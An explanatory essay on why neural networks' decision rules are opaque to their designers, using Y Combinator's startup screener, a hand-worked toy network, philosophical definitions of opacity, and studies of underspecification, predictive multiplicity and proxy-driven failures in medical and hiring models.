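# Neural networks whose decision rules their designers cannot state, and whether such systems can be trusted

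## A startup screener that could not say what it looked for

A neural network is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers by running the network on examples and correcting it whenever its output is wrong. Its builders choose the examples, the layout and the measure of success. The trained network has a decision rule, meaning the mapping from inputs to decisions that it actually follows, but in many cases its builders cannot state that rule.

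Y Combinator is an American investor that puts young companies through a three-month programme and, on its current terms, invests $500,000 in each. Around 2016 it used a neural network, trained on past applications and how those companies had fared, to help sift new applicants. Its president, Sam Altman, said that he did not know what the network looked for and that the network could provide no explanation. Tad Friend reported this in a profile of Altman in *The New Yorker* in October 2016.

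Very little else about the bot seems to be public. Its design is unknown, and so is whether the companies it favoured did better than the ones it passed over. It is also unclear how much weight the people who read applications gave its output. That may be the most important gap, because a network that only reorders a reading pile does much less harm when it errs than one that throws out half the pile. Applicants would struggle to work out the rule from their own results, since Y Combinator's *Frequently Asked Questions* page says the firm gives no feedback to people it does not invite to interview.

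By August 2021 Y Combinator was describing its admissions as human work. In *Inside YC*, an engineer's account of the team, Thurman (2021) wrote: "There's no secret machine learning model that can find companies with great potential." A team of five ran the process, and people used custom software to read the tens of thousands of applications that came in each year. The team also reviewed rejected applications from companies that later raised money elsewhere, to see what its readers had missed. Thurman does not mention the earlier bot, which Y Combinator may have dropped by then or may only ever have used as a minor aid.

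Machine scoring returned in another form in 2026 with Paxel, a free Y Combinator tool whose terms of use took effect that April. Paxel analyses records of programmers' sessions with AI coding assistants, sending excerpts to a language model, either Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, to summarise and score. Y Combinator's *How we handle your data* lists five scales: execution leverage, steering, engineering quality, product thinking and planning. In its sample record, a programmer who reworked a login system gets 8.0 for steering and 6.5 for product thinking, along with a few sentences of description. Applicants to one event, Startup School Taipei, can attach their Paxel results. Y Combinator says that staff reviewing those applications can then see the scores, but it does not say how much the scores count.

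Paxel's page calls the tool an experiment and adds that "Nobody really knows yet what it means to build well with coding agents." Y Combinator's *Paxel Terms of Use* (2026) warn that its outputs may be inaccurate or misleading. These warnings are sensible, but a 6.5 for product thinking still looks like a measurement, and a reviewer cannot check what it measured. The descriptive text beside the score makes it easier to accept, but that text summarizes what the programmer did without explaining why the score was 6.5 rather than 8.

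### How a network comes by its rule

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network as a set of connected nodes arranged in layers, loosely modelled on the neurons of a brain. The inputs are numbers. For a startup application, they might be the company's monthly revenue, the number of founders, or a code for each word in a written answer. Each node in the first layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, which is the strength of that connection, and adds up the results, usually along with a constant. It then applies a simple operation, such as replacing any negative total with zero, and passes the result to the next layer, which does the same. The last layer produces the output, such as a score.

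The network's weights and constants are its parameters. Training adjusts them, and afterward they stay the same for every applicant. The numbers that the nodes compute are activations, which differ for each applicant. An engineer with access to the system can print all the parameters, and all the activations for any given case, to as many decimal places as they want.

Training begins with more or less random parameters, so the first outputs are useless. The procedure runs the network on an example with a known answer and measures the error. It then calculates, for each parameter, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made the error smaller, and moves the parameter a little in that direction. It repeats this with the next example. Training a large network takes billions of examples or more, and each correction changes the network very little.

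The designers of a screener like Y Combinator's would have had to decide which past applications to include, what counts as a company doing well (perhaps money raised, or survival for five years), how many layers to use and how large the corrections should be. Their data would also have been incomplete, since there is no record of how companies that never got in would have done in the programme. No one would have had to write down a preference for founders with previous experience, or for any other trait, and any such preference in the finished network would have come from the corrections.

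The companies that make the largest networks describe their own products in much the same way. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge," and calls the result a web of connections that no human can easily decipher. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the strategies the company's models learn are at first inscrutable to their developers. Both companies have some reason to stress the problem, because they are promoting research meant to reduce it. Still, there is little reason to doubt them, since it is unflattering for a manufacturer to admit that it does not understand most of what its product does.

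Claude and GPT are large language models, which are networks trained on a very large amount of text to perform tasks such as writing, translating or summarising. Developers first train a model on a broad collection of material, much of it from the internet, and then refine it, partly by rewarding outputs they want and penalising ones they do not. The model produces text in reply to a typed request, so users can give it a new task without retraining it. Someone who wants applications scored can describe the scales in ordinary English and paste in an application. Anyone with access to the request can read it, but how the model turns the request and the application into a particular score still depends on the model's parameters.

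Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without the intermediate steps answers "a sugar cube" and justifies it line by line, explaining that a white cube appears dark once it is in the coffee. A model with a chain of thought checks the clues against a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, then chooses coffee beans. Developers train models to write out the steps mainly because it helps with harder problems.

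It also changes the situation Altman described. A network that outputs only a score cannot explain it, while a language model that scores an application will explain the score fluently if asked. But the same parameters produce both the score and the explanation, and the sugar cube example shows how readily a model can give reasons for a bad answer. People have to test whether the explanation matches what determined the score.

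### A screener small enough to check by hand

It is easier to see what a decision rule is, and how one can exist without an author, in a network with only a handful of parameters. Imagine a screener that takes three yes-or-no facts about an applicant, each written as 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- *g*: the company is growing
- *r*: a founder has run a startup before
- *l*: the written answers are long

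The network has two nodes in the middle and one at the end:

h1 = max(0, g + l − 1)

h2 = max(0, r − l)

score = 2 × h1 + h2

The expression "max(0, …)" means that a negative total becomes zero. An applicant gets an interview if the score is at least 1. For a growing company whose first-time founder writes long answers, g = 1, r = 0 and l = 1. Then h1 is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The total for h2 is 0 − 1 = −1, which becomes 0. The score is 2, so the founder gets an interview. The values of h1 and h2 are the activations. The parameters are the numbers that stay the same for every applicant, such as the 2 in front of h1, the −1 inside it, and the weight of −1 that l has in h2.

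These parameters are made up for the example, but training could have arrived at them. Suppose that the training goal is a score of 2 for every past company that did well and 0 for every one that did badly, which puts the interview threshold halfway. Suppose also that the nodes h1 and h2 already have their final form, and that the weight on h1, which will end up at 2, currently stands at 0.5. The next example is a growing company with long answers that did well. Its h1 is 1 and its h2 is 0, so its score is 0.5, and it should have been 2. A common way to correct a weight is

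new weight = old weight + 0.1 × (target − score) × activation

where the activation is the number that the weight multiplies and 0.1 is a step size that the designers picked. The weight on h1 goes up by 0.1 × 1.5 × 1 = 0.15, to 0.65. The weight on h2 does not move, because its activation was 0 and it had no part in the error. A second company of the same kind brings the weight on h1 to 0.785. If all such companies did well, the weight creeps towards 2 and the corrections shrink to almost nothing.

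The weight on h2 affects only applicants who have run a startup before and write short answers. If half of those in the records did well and half did badly, the upward and downward corrections balance at a weight of about 1, which puts these applicants right at the interview threshold. The designers chose the targets, the step size and the threshold, but never considered whether experienced founders with short answers should get an interview.

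Few people could work out this network's rule by looking at its three formulas. But with three yes-or-no inputs, there are only eight possible kinds of applicant, and anyone can work through them all.

| Growth (g) | Prior startup (r) | Long answers (l) | h1 | h2 | Score | Interview? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
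| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | yes |

The top four rows are the applicants with short answers. They get interviews if they have run a startup before, whether or not their company is growing. In the bottom four rows, where the answers are long, applicants get interviews if their company is growing, and their history as founders makes no difference.

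The length of an applicant's answers determines whether the decision depends on the founder's experience or the company's growth. An experienced founder whose company is not growing gets an interview only with short answers, while a first-time founder with a growing company needs long ones. A simple tally would miss this effect, because two of the four kinds of applicant with long answers get interviews, and so do two of the four with short answers. If all eight kinds were equally common, an auditor who compared the two interview rates would find them identical and might well report that length has no effect.

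Listing every case would settle most questions about what a network does if it were practical, but each additional yes-or-no input doubles the list. Ten inputs give 1,024 cases, twenty give about a million, and thirty, which is still a short application form, give about 1.07 billion. A person checking one case every second without stopping would need 34 years to check all the cases for thirty inputs. A computer can check a billion cases of a small network quickly, but with sixty inputs, a computer checking a billion cases a second would need more than 36 years.

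Real applications are even harder to analyze because they contain prose. If each word of a 100-word answer could be any of 10,000 words, there would be 10 to the power of 400 possible answers. Most would be gibberish, and the only way to find the sensible ones would be to read them. The networks that process prose are also far larger than the toy network, with billions of weights instead of a handful.

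Speed alone would not reveal the screener's rule. The eight rows became a rule only when someone sorted them by answer length and noticed a pattern that could be put in a sentence. A billion rows of yes and no would record the screener's behaviour completely, so a person could look up its decision on any applicant. That person would still not know what the decisions were based on, and there may be no short sentence that explains it.

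## What it means for a network to be opaque

A system is opaque when people cannot say why it decides as it does, even if they can read all its parameters. People also call a system opaque, or a "black box", when someone is keeping its workings secret. Reading every weight in Y Combinator's screener would not have helped Altman understand its decisions, and a rejected applicant could not have obtained the weights at all.

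### Secrecy, skill and scale

Much of the later writing on opacity builds on Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), which distinguishes three sources of opacity. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) lists them as corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. Disclosure removes the first, and taking a course or hiring an expert removes the second. Neither remedy does much about scale and complexity, which hinder experts nearly as much as everyone else.

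A network's size is part of that trouble. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that a person with the skill needed to understand a network may still fail because it has too many connections and weights to go through. The network's form matters too, as the toy screener's three short formulas showed, because each weight is a number and someone has to work out what reason, if any, it corresponds to.

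### A definition relative to a knower and a time

Burrell's paper does not define opacity itself, an omission that the essay *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* calls somewhat annoying. The philosopher Paul Humphreys had offered a definition seven years earlier. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, was writing about scientific simulations, in which a computer does far more arithmetic than any person could follow. He defined "epistemic" opacity, meaning opacity that has to do with knowledge, in a weaker and a stronger version:

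- A process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know, at that time, all of its "epistemically relevant elements".
- A process is *essentially* opaque to a person if it is impossible, given that person's nature, for them to know all of those elements.

*Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) describes a relevant element as one that a person could cite to explain another element or the system's output. It also points out that, under the definition, whether something is opaque depends on who is trying to understand it. The toy screener was opaque to anyone who had just seen its three formulas. It stopped being opaque to them once they had sorted its eight cases by answer length, although the network had not changed.

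Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds Humphreys's definition hard to apply because it does not settle what counts as a relevant element. If the elements are large chunks of computation, they are few, and a scientist may well know them all. If they are single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that every addition is relevant.

Beisbart also doubts that knowing the elements would be enough. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who has checked every step of a huge simulation. She knows that a variable rose above 1 at a certain step, but she may not see which earlier values caused the rise, or what would have happened if one of them had been different.

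The same gap can exist with the toy screener. Someone could compute all eight scores correctly and still not know what would happen if the weight of *l* in h2 were 0 instead of −1. A person who understands the rule can quickly see that long answers would no longer cancel out experience, so experienced founders would always get interviews. The decision would change only for experienced founders with long answers whose companies are not growing.

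Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition is less precise than Humphreys's, but it suits networks better because it allows for partial understanding and focuses on explaining the outcome rather than listing the method's parts.

### What a network looks for, and how it came to look for it

*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) separates two kinds of ignorance. Prediction opacity is not knowing which real-world patterns the trained network uses. Learning opacity is not understanding how and why the weights changed as they did during training. A person can know which patterns a network uses without knowing anything about training. For example, readers of the toy screener's table know its rule completely, although no one trained it.

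Designers have the training procedure, its settings, the data and the code. Stein and Raidl accept that these completely describe the process, yet even experts often cannot predict how training will go until they run it. The random starting weights can matter a great deal. Stein and Raidl cite an experiment by He and colleagues (2015) in which a network learned a classification task from one set of starting conditions but not from another that differed in a single setting. Small changes to the data can also matter. Koh and Liang (2017) altered one training image too slightly for a person to notice, and the resulting network gave different answers on 16 of 30 test images.

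The weights also affect one another while they are moving. Suppose that training could adjust the weight on *g* inside h1, which stands at 1 in the toy screener. For a growing company with long answers, the correction to that weight would be

0.1 × (target − score) × (weight on h1) × g

When the weight on h1 is 0.5, the score is 0.5 and the correction is 0.1 × 1.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.075. If the weight on h1 were 1, the correction would be 0.1. If it were 2, the correction would be zero, because the score would already be right. How far one weight moves depends on the current value of the other, which is also changing. In a large network, this happens among billions of weights at once.

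Stein and Raidl conclude that some sources of opacity "may be irreducible", since removing them would change how networks learn. They are right to say "may", because their argument is about training. However complicated the training was, researchers can still study the finished network, whose weights no longer change. A coarser understanding of training may also be possible, and Stein and Raidl suggest looking for one. Some general results already exist. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions mathematical bounds that help explain why networks often do better on new cases when they have trained on more data, although nobody could work out from such bounds what a particular screener looks for.

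### What is missing when every weight is public

Some developers publish the weights of their networks, which disposes of secrecy. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, gives a way to say what is still missing. She distinguishes three things that a person might know about a program:

- *functional transparency*: which algorithm the program follows, meaning the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs
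- *structural transparency*: how the code carries out that algorithm
- *run transparency*: what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data

A person can have any of these without the others. Creel describes telescopes carried by high-altitude balloons, where cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics. A scientist might know the algorithm and the code perfectly and still not know that a particular measurement was corrupted.

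Anyone who has a network's weights and an input can trace how each node responds, so Creel grants that people can know how the code works, at least for smaller networks. Whoever runs the network can also record the hardware and data used. The algorithm is the level that remains opaque. A machine learning system involves two algorithms, the training procedure that people wrote and a learned algorithm that nobody wrote. Publishing the weights discloses the learned algorithm only in the way that the toy screener's three formulas disclose its rule. The formulas contain everything needed to work out the rule, but not a plain statement of it in terms of answer length.

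### Four hard cases

Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose debts exceed 40% of their income, and keeps this rule secret. By Humphreys's weaker definition, the rule is opaque to applicants. It is not essentially opaque to them, because the lender could explain it in one sentence. If a system counts as opaque only when it remains so to someone who has read its parameters, the rule is secret but not opaque. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, seems to be a real example. Doboszewski and Elder, drawing on the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, describe it as a black box because it is proprietary, although its documentation indicates that it is not too complex to understand. Someone therefore chose to keep it opaque, which bears on what courts and companies owe the people they judge.

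A network with published weights is the reverse of the lender's formula, because nothing is hidden and experts still cannot state the rule. Humphreys's weaker definition covers both, so it is not enough by itself for deciding whether to demand disclosure or fund research. Burrell's sources of opacity are more useful for that decision.

Huge hand-written programs are harder to classify. Creel's example is the climate model, which joins separate models of the oceans, ice, clouds and vegetation. Over the years, programmers add "kludges", local patches that make the program run but have no basis in theory. Perhaps none of the people who wrote the code can state the algorithm that the whole program follows. This suggests that hand-written programs can also be opaque to experts, although *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) treats that kind of opacity as specific to machine learning. A programmer puzzled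 by a line of code may still be able to ask the colleague who wrote it why it is there, whereas no one had a reason for any particular weight in a network. This difference is small for an old program whose programmers have all left.

The last case is an investor who is good at picking founders and cannot say how she does it. According to an essay on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026), it is uncontroversial that many of our brain processes are inaccessible to us, even though we can track their inputs and outputs. Her judgement is opaque to her and to everyone else by Humphreys's weaker definition, and perhaps by the stronger one too. In one respect, she is harder to study than a network, because nobody can list the parameters behind her judgement or have her assess the same application a thousand times without remembering it. None of these definitions applies only to machines, so anyone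 who thinks that human opacity does not excuse machine opacity needs a further argument about trust.

### Whether large networks are essentially opaque

Humphreys later extended his views from simulations to deep networks, meaning those with many layers, and Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, reconstructs his reasoning before arguing against its pessimism. The case for essential opacity needs roughly four premises:

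1. To know why a network decided as it did, a person must know all of the relevant elements, including what its activations represent.
2. Training built those representations, and they need not match any concept that people have.
3. There are too many elements for a person to go through, and no summary short enough to grasp would keep what matters.
4. The limits on human memory, speed and lifespan belong to human nature.

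If all four are true, it is impossible, given human nature, for anyone to know why a large network decides as it does.

The usual reply challenges the fourth premise by holding that opacity is relative to the tools people have now. *Solving the Black Box Problem* reads Humphreys's "impossible" as a matter of practical limits on time, money and computing power, which can change. Humphreys allows that if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that now require simulation, the opacity would disappear. He also compares the limits of the mind with those of the eye, writing that humans cannot, even in principle, see atoms. But scientists have learned a great deal about atoms by using instruments, so the comparison helps his opponents at least as much as it helps him. Beisbart dislikes the stronger definition because if opacity means that understanding is impossible, there is no way to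 overcome it.

The first premise sets too high a standard. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. Its owner would have a huge amount of computer tape and no way to recognise turbulence or temperature in it. A billion rows of a screener's decisions would be just as little help. Understanding doesn't always require such detail either, since people understood a good deal about temperature long before anyone could track a molecule. Someone who wants to know why a screener turned down one founder may need to know only a small part of what goes on inside it.

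The second premise, that a network's concepts need not match human ones, has more support. Ratti gives the example of psychiatry, where specialists help to choose the measurements that a model will use, such as the thickness of the brain's cortex. A deep network can construct its own features from the raw scan, and specialists may not recognise them. But the premise leaves open how many of the network's concepts do match ours. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) pictures the two sets of concepts as overlapping circles, so the loss of understanding depends on how much of importance lies outside the overlap. The same paper describes an opposing conjecture, Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people could understand everything that a network does, given enough time, good explanations, and aids to memory and thought. A weaker form claims this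 for most of what a network does. Nobody has proved either form.

Most of the argument now rests on the remaining claim, that no short summary of the network's rule would do. The size of a network does not establish this. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), a review, says that a complex network can still learn simple representations because training tends to push it towards them, and reports many cases where this happened. Physics is a favourable place to look for such cases, though, since many of its laws fit on one line. There may be no short law for which startups succeed, and a network that predicted them well might rely on thousands of small regularities that no summary could include. People's ability to find out which kind of rule a given network has learned depends on their tools for looking inside it, and in 2026 researchers still disagreed about how much a person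 can learn from a single neuron.

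## Whether the data fix one decision rule

Designers who cannot read a network's rule cannot infer it from the network's accuracy, because more than one rule can be right about nearly every past case. The toy screener, for example, goes by the founder's history when the answers are short and by the company's growth when they are long. A simpler rival ignores length and interviews anyone who has a growing company or a prior startup. The rules look quite different, yet they agree on six of the eight kinds of applicant. The rival interviews the other two kinds, applicants with growth alone and short answers and applicants with a prior startup alone and long answers, while the toy screener turns both away.

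If the records contain neither kind of applicant, the two rules fit the records equally well. Designers usually hold back some records from training and test the network on those, but this does not help distinguish the rules, because the held-back records lack the same applicants.

The rule that a network ends up with can then depend on its random starting weights. Imagine that the toy screener has two more nodes:

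h3 = max(0, g − r − l)

h4 = max(0, r + l − g − 1)

The score now also includes the activations of h3 and h4, each multiplied by its own weight. The activation of h3 is 1 for applicants with growth alone and short answers, and 0 for everyone else. The activation of h4 is 1 only for applicants with a prior startup alone and long answers. Training corrects a weight in proportion to the activation it multiplies, so if the records contain no such applicants, these two weights keep their random starting values. A growing company with a first-time founder and short answers scores 0.2 and gets no interview if the weight on h3 starts at 0.2, but gets one if the weight starts at 1.3. The network follows the toy screener's original rule if both weights start below 1, and the rival rule if both start at 1 or above. If only one starts below 1, the network follows one of two other rules, and all four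 rules give identical decisions on the records.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-back data from the same source as the training data. One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic with two unknowns: β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the average number of days for which they are infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so the case counts determine only that difference. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 fits the same early counts as a β of 0.7 with a D of 2, because both give a rate of 0.2 a day. But the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first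 pair of values, and about 5% with the second.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in large networks. They trained 50 copies of a common image classifier, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and other random choices in training. Each copy correctly identified about 75.9% of ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points across copies. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Even on the ordinary photographs, two copies gave different answers 16% of the time on average.

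They found a similar effect in ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease. The networks differed more in accuracy on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. The camera test had only 287 images, but chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference (p = 0.007).

When a model is used to make decisions about people, what happens to a person can depend on which of several similarly accurate models the designers choose. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) proposed two ways to measure how much such models disagree. Both compare the most accurate model the designers can find with every other model whose error rate is nearly as low.

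- *Ambiguity* is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one rival.
- *Discrepancy* is the largest share of predictions that would change if a single rival replaced the original model.

Marx and colleagues measured both on records of defendants scored by COMPAS, an American program that predicts reoffending. One competing model that was 1% less accurate than the best model gave a conflicting prediction for more than 17% of people. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on which model was chosen. These models were simple weighted sums that anyone could read, so the problem is not limited to neural networks. It may also affect some groups more than others. In a similar analysis of rearrest predictions, *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) reports an ambiguity of 98% for Hispanic people, 49% for white people and 39% for African Americans.

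Accuracy limits how much rival models can disagree. When two models give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so the number of disagreements cannot exceed their combined number of errors. If each model is wrong about 10% of the people in the records, they can disagree about at most 20% of them. If neither is wrong about anyone in the records, they must agree about all of those people, but they may still disagree about new applicants, as the toy screener and its rival do.

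Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, studied 1,500 networks that classify medical images. They trained them in groups of 50, and the networks within a group differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. The choice of network affected the answer for 1.2% of images in one group that classified blood cells, and for 50% in one that classified breast ultrasounds. The 50% figure is less serious than it sounds, because an image counts as affected if even one of the 50 networks classifies it differently from the others, and the ultrasound test had only 156 images.

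In the study's main statistical test, only two networks were distinguishably worse than the best in their group. That test can miss small differences, and an image-by-image comparison found many more. Still, every group contained networks that were indistinguishable from the best on both tests. Lockfisch and colleagues suggest running several networks and sending a case to a doctor whenever they disagree. This made the answers more accurate and less arbitrary, but on chest X-rays the networks sometimes agreed on a wrong answer.

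*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), a paper on the European Union's AI law, argues that if equally accurate models conflict sharply over a person, none of them can reliably predict that person's outcome. This seems right, and it means a founder may learn very little from a screener's overall accuracy about how reliable their own score is. Human reviewers could reduce the effect by overruling doubtful scores. But *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) points out that research on rival models has generally not tested whether a different score changes the reviewer's decision.

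An arbitrary rejection does less harm if the applicant can apply elsewhere and face a different rule. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied 3 million job applicants screened by one vendor's algorithms. Among those who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% for all ten, more than chance would produce.

### When the wrong rule fits the records best

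In an underspecified problem, a good rule and a bad one fit the data equally well, and chance may determine which one the network learns. Sometimes the bad rule fits better, and then training with a new random seed is likely to produce the same fault. Usually this happens because the model relies on a proxy, a feature that was correlated with the desired outcome in the training data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer network that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks were good evidence of cancer in the training images, but they would be missing from images of patients no doctor had yet examined.

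#### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an American project from the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method based on a weighted sum. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

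Another system in the project produced rules that people could read, including the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The records fit this rule because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to send these patients home would have taken away the treatment that had lowered their risk. Testing on held-back records could not have exposed the danger, because the asthma patients in those records had also received intensive care.

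The researchers inferred that the neural networks must also have learned the asthma rule, since it was in the data, but nobody found it inside the networks. The researchers knew several ways to correct the rule, such as leaving asthma out of the inputs, but they could not tell what else needed correcting. They therefore chose logistic regression, where they could see and change the weight on asthma.

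Their caution looks justified, because when Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on data from the project covering 14,199 patients, it too treated asthma as protective, along with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care. In the slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) adds heart disease to the list and notes that the original model is correct for an insurer. An insurer wants to know how such patients usually fare with the care they usually get, but a hospital deciding whether to provide that care needs to know what would happen without it.

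#### COVID-19 and the source of an X-ray

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported networks that could detect the disease accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way to find out what such networks learn. The 408 positive images came from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and the negative images came from a collection of about 112,000 X-rays from one American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly. One such difference was the style of the markers that label the body's left and right sides.

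The networks did well on held-back images from the same sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from a hospital system in Valencia, Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose about a million-fold, far more than after swapping random patches of the same size. They tested only one pair of images this way, but the markers also differed consistently between the two collections, so a network could have learned to use them.

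Testing at a new hospital does not expose every proxy. DeGrave and colleagues found that a network could also recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from other hospitals. If more men than women tested positive everywhere, a network could score better than chance at a new hospital partly by identifying the men.

These networks probably did little direct harm. The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington department where the study took place, reported that their use on patients was probably rare or nonexistent, since doctors mostly relied on laboratory tests. Later work suggests that careful data collection helps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that image sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. Those three datasets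 could still contain other proxies for the diagnosis. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that simply adding more images does not necessarily help, and that the problem extends beyond COVID-19.

#### Cost as a measure of need

In both cases, the models picked up a proxy from their inputs. Designers can also choose a proxy themselves, by training a model to predict something that stands in for what they want to know. For example, American health systems used a commercial algorithm to identify patients whose complex needs called for extra care. The algorithm predicted each patient's future medical costs, on the reasonable assumption that sicker patients tend to cost more.

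*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the algorithm's scores with measures of patients' health. The sample had 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* describes the design and results. Patients who scored in the 97th percentile or above qualified for the programme automatically. At that level, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The algorithm still predicted costs accurately for both groups, but health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients because Black patients had less access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the bias would raise the Black share of patients who got extra help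 from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Knowing the algorithm's rule would not have been enough to reveal the bias, because a rule that predicts costs well looks successful when cost is the target. The researchers found the bias by comparing the scores with the patients' health. The manufacturer confirmed their finding on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a new target that combined cost with health. This cut the bias by 86% according to Chicago Booth, or 84% according to PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased*.

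More recent research has looked for ways to detect a bad target sooner. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method called AEquity, which compares possible targets such as total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions. The paper reports that 1,024 patients were enough to identify the least biased target. But the method can only compare recorded outcomes, and startup investors lack many of the records they would need.

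### Companies whose outcomes are missing

An investor usually learns how a company turned out only if it funded that company. This is the selective labels problem, in which past decisions determine which cases have a known outcome. The problem also affects hiring. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) describes a model that predicted hiring managers' choices from applicants' CVs with an AUC of 0.68. The test included only shortlisted applicants, so the 0.68 may not hold for those screened out earlier.

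Selection can remove the cases that would distinguish two rules. Suppose Y Combinator had never funded a growing company whose first-time founder wrote short answers, or a company with no growth whose experienced founder wrote long ones. Then no amount of data on its funded companies would show whether the toy screener or its rival was better.

Selection can also reverse a pattern. Suppose 1,000 first-time founders and 200 experienced founders apply to an investor, and 50 of the first group (5%) and 60 of the second (30%) would succeed if funded. The investor is wary of first-time founders and funds only the 50 who impress it most, of whom 25 succeed. It funds 100 of the experienced founders, of whom 40 succeed. In its records, the success rate is now 50% for first-time founders and 40% for experienced ones. A network trained on those records could learn to count experience against an applicant,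 and it would look accurate when tested on other funded companies.

An investor's help makes the records even harder to interpret. If Y Combinator's partners spent most of their time on the companies that seemed weakest, and rescued many of them, early weakness might look like a good sign, as asthma did. The designers could instead train a network on the firm's own admission decisions, which exist for every applicant. But then it would learn to copy the decisions of the people who read the applications, including their mistakes.

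In 2021, Thurman described a review of rejected companies that later raised money from other investors. The review recovers some of the missing outcomes, but raising money is only a proxy for doing well, and other investors may share Y Combinator's blind spots. It also cannot identify companies that would have succeeded with Y Combinator's help but closed without it.

*YC Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) shows how well a crude proxy can predict startup performance. The task is to predict which of the 196 startups in Y Combinator's winter 2026 group would be doing best just before Demo Day, when they present to investors. Benhenda's baseline counts the Google results that mention each company's web address between 17 August and 31 October 2025, before the application deadline. The 20 companies with the most mentions included 6 of the 11 top performers for which Benhenda had figures on revenue, users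 or other signs of demand. Picking 20 at random would find about one of the 11.

The same 20 companies included 14 of the top 20 on the benchmark's overall score, but this is weaker evidence. For companies without published figures, the overall score is based on Google mentions during the programme, so the baseline partly uses one count of mentions to predict another. Even the 6 out of 11 may overstate how well the baseline predicts, since companies that seek publicity are probably more likely both to publish their figures and to appear on Google. The benchmark also covers only companies that Y Combinator had already funded, and follows them for a few months.

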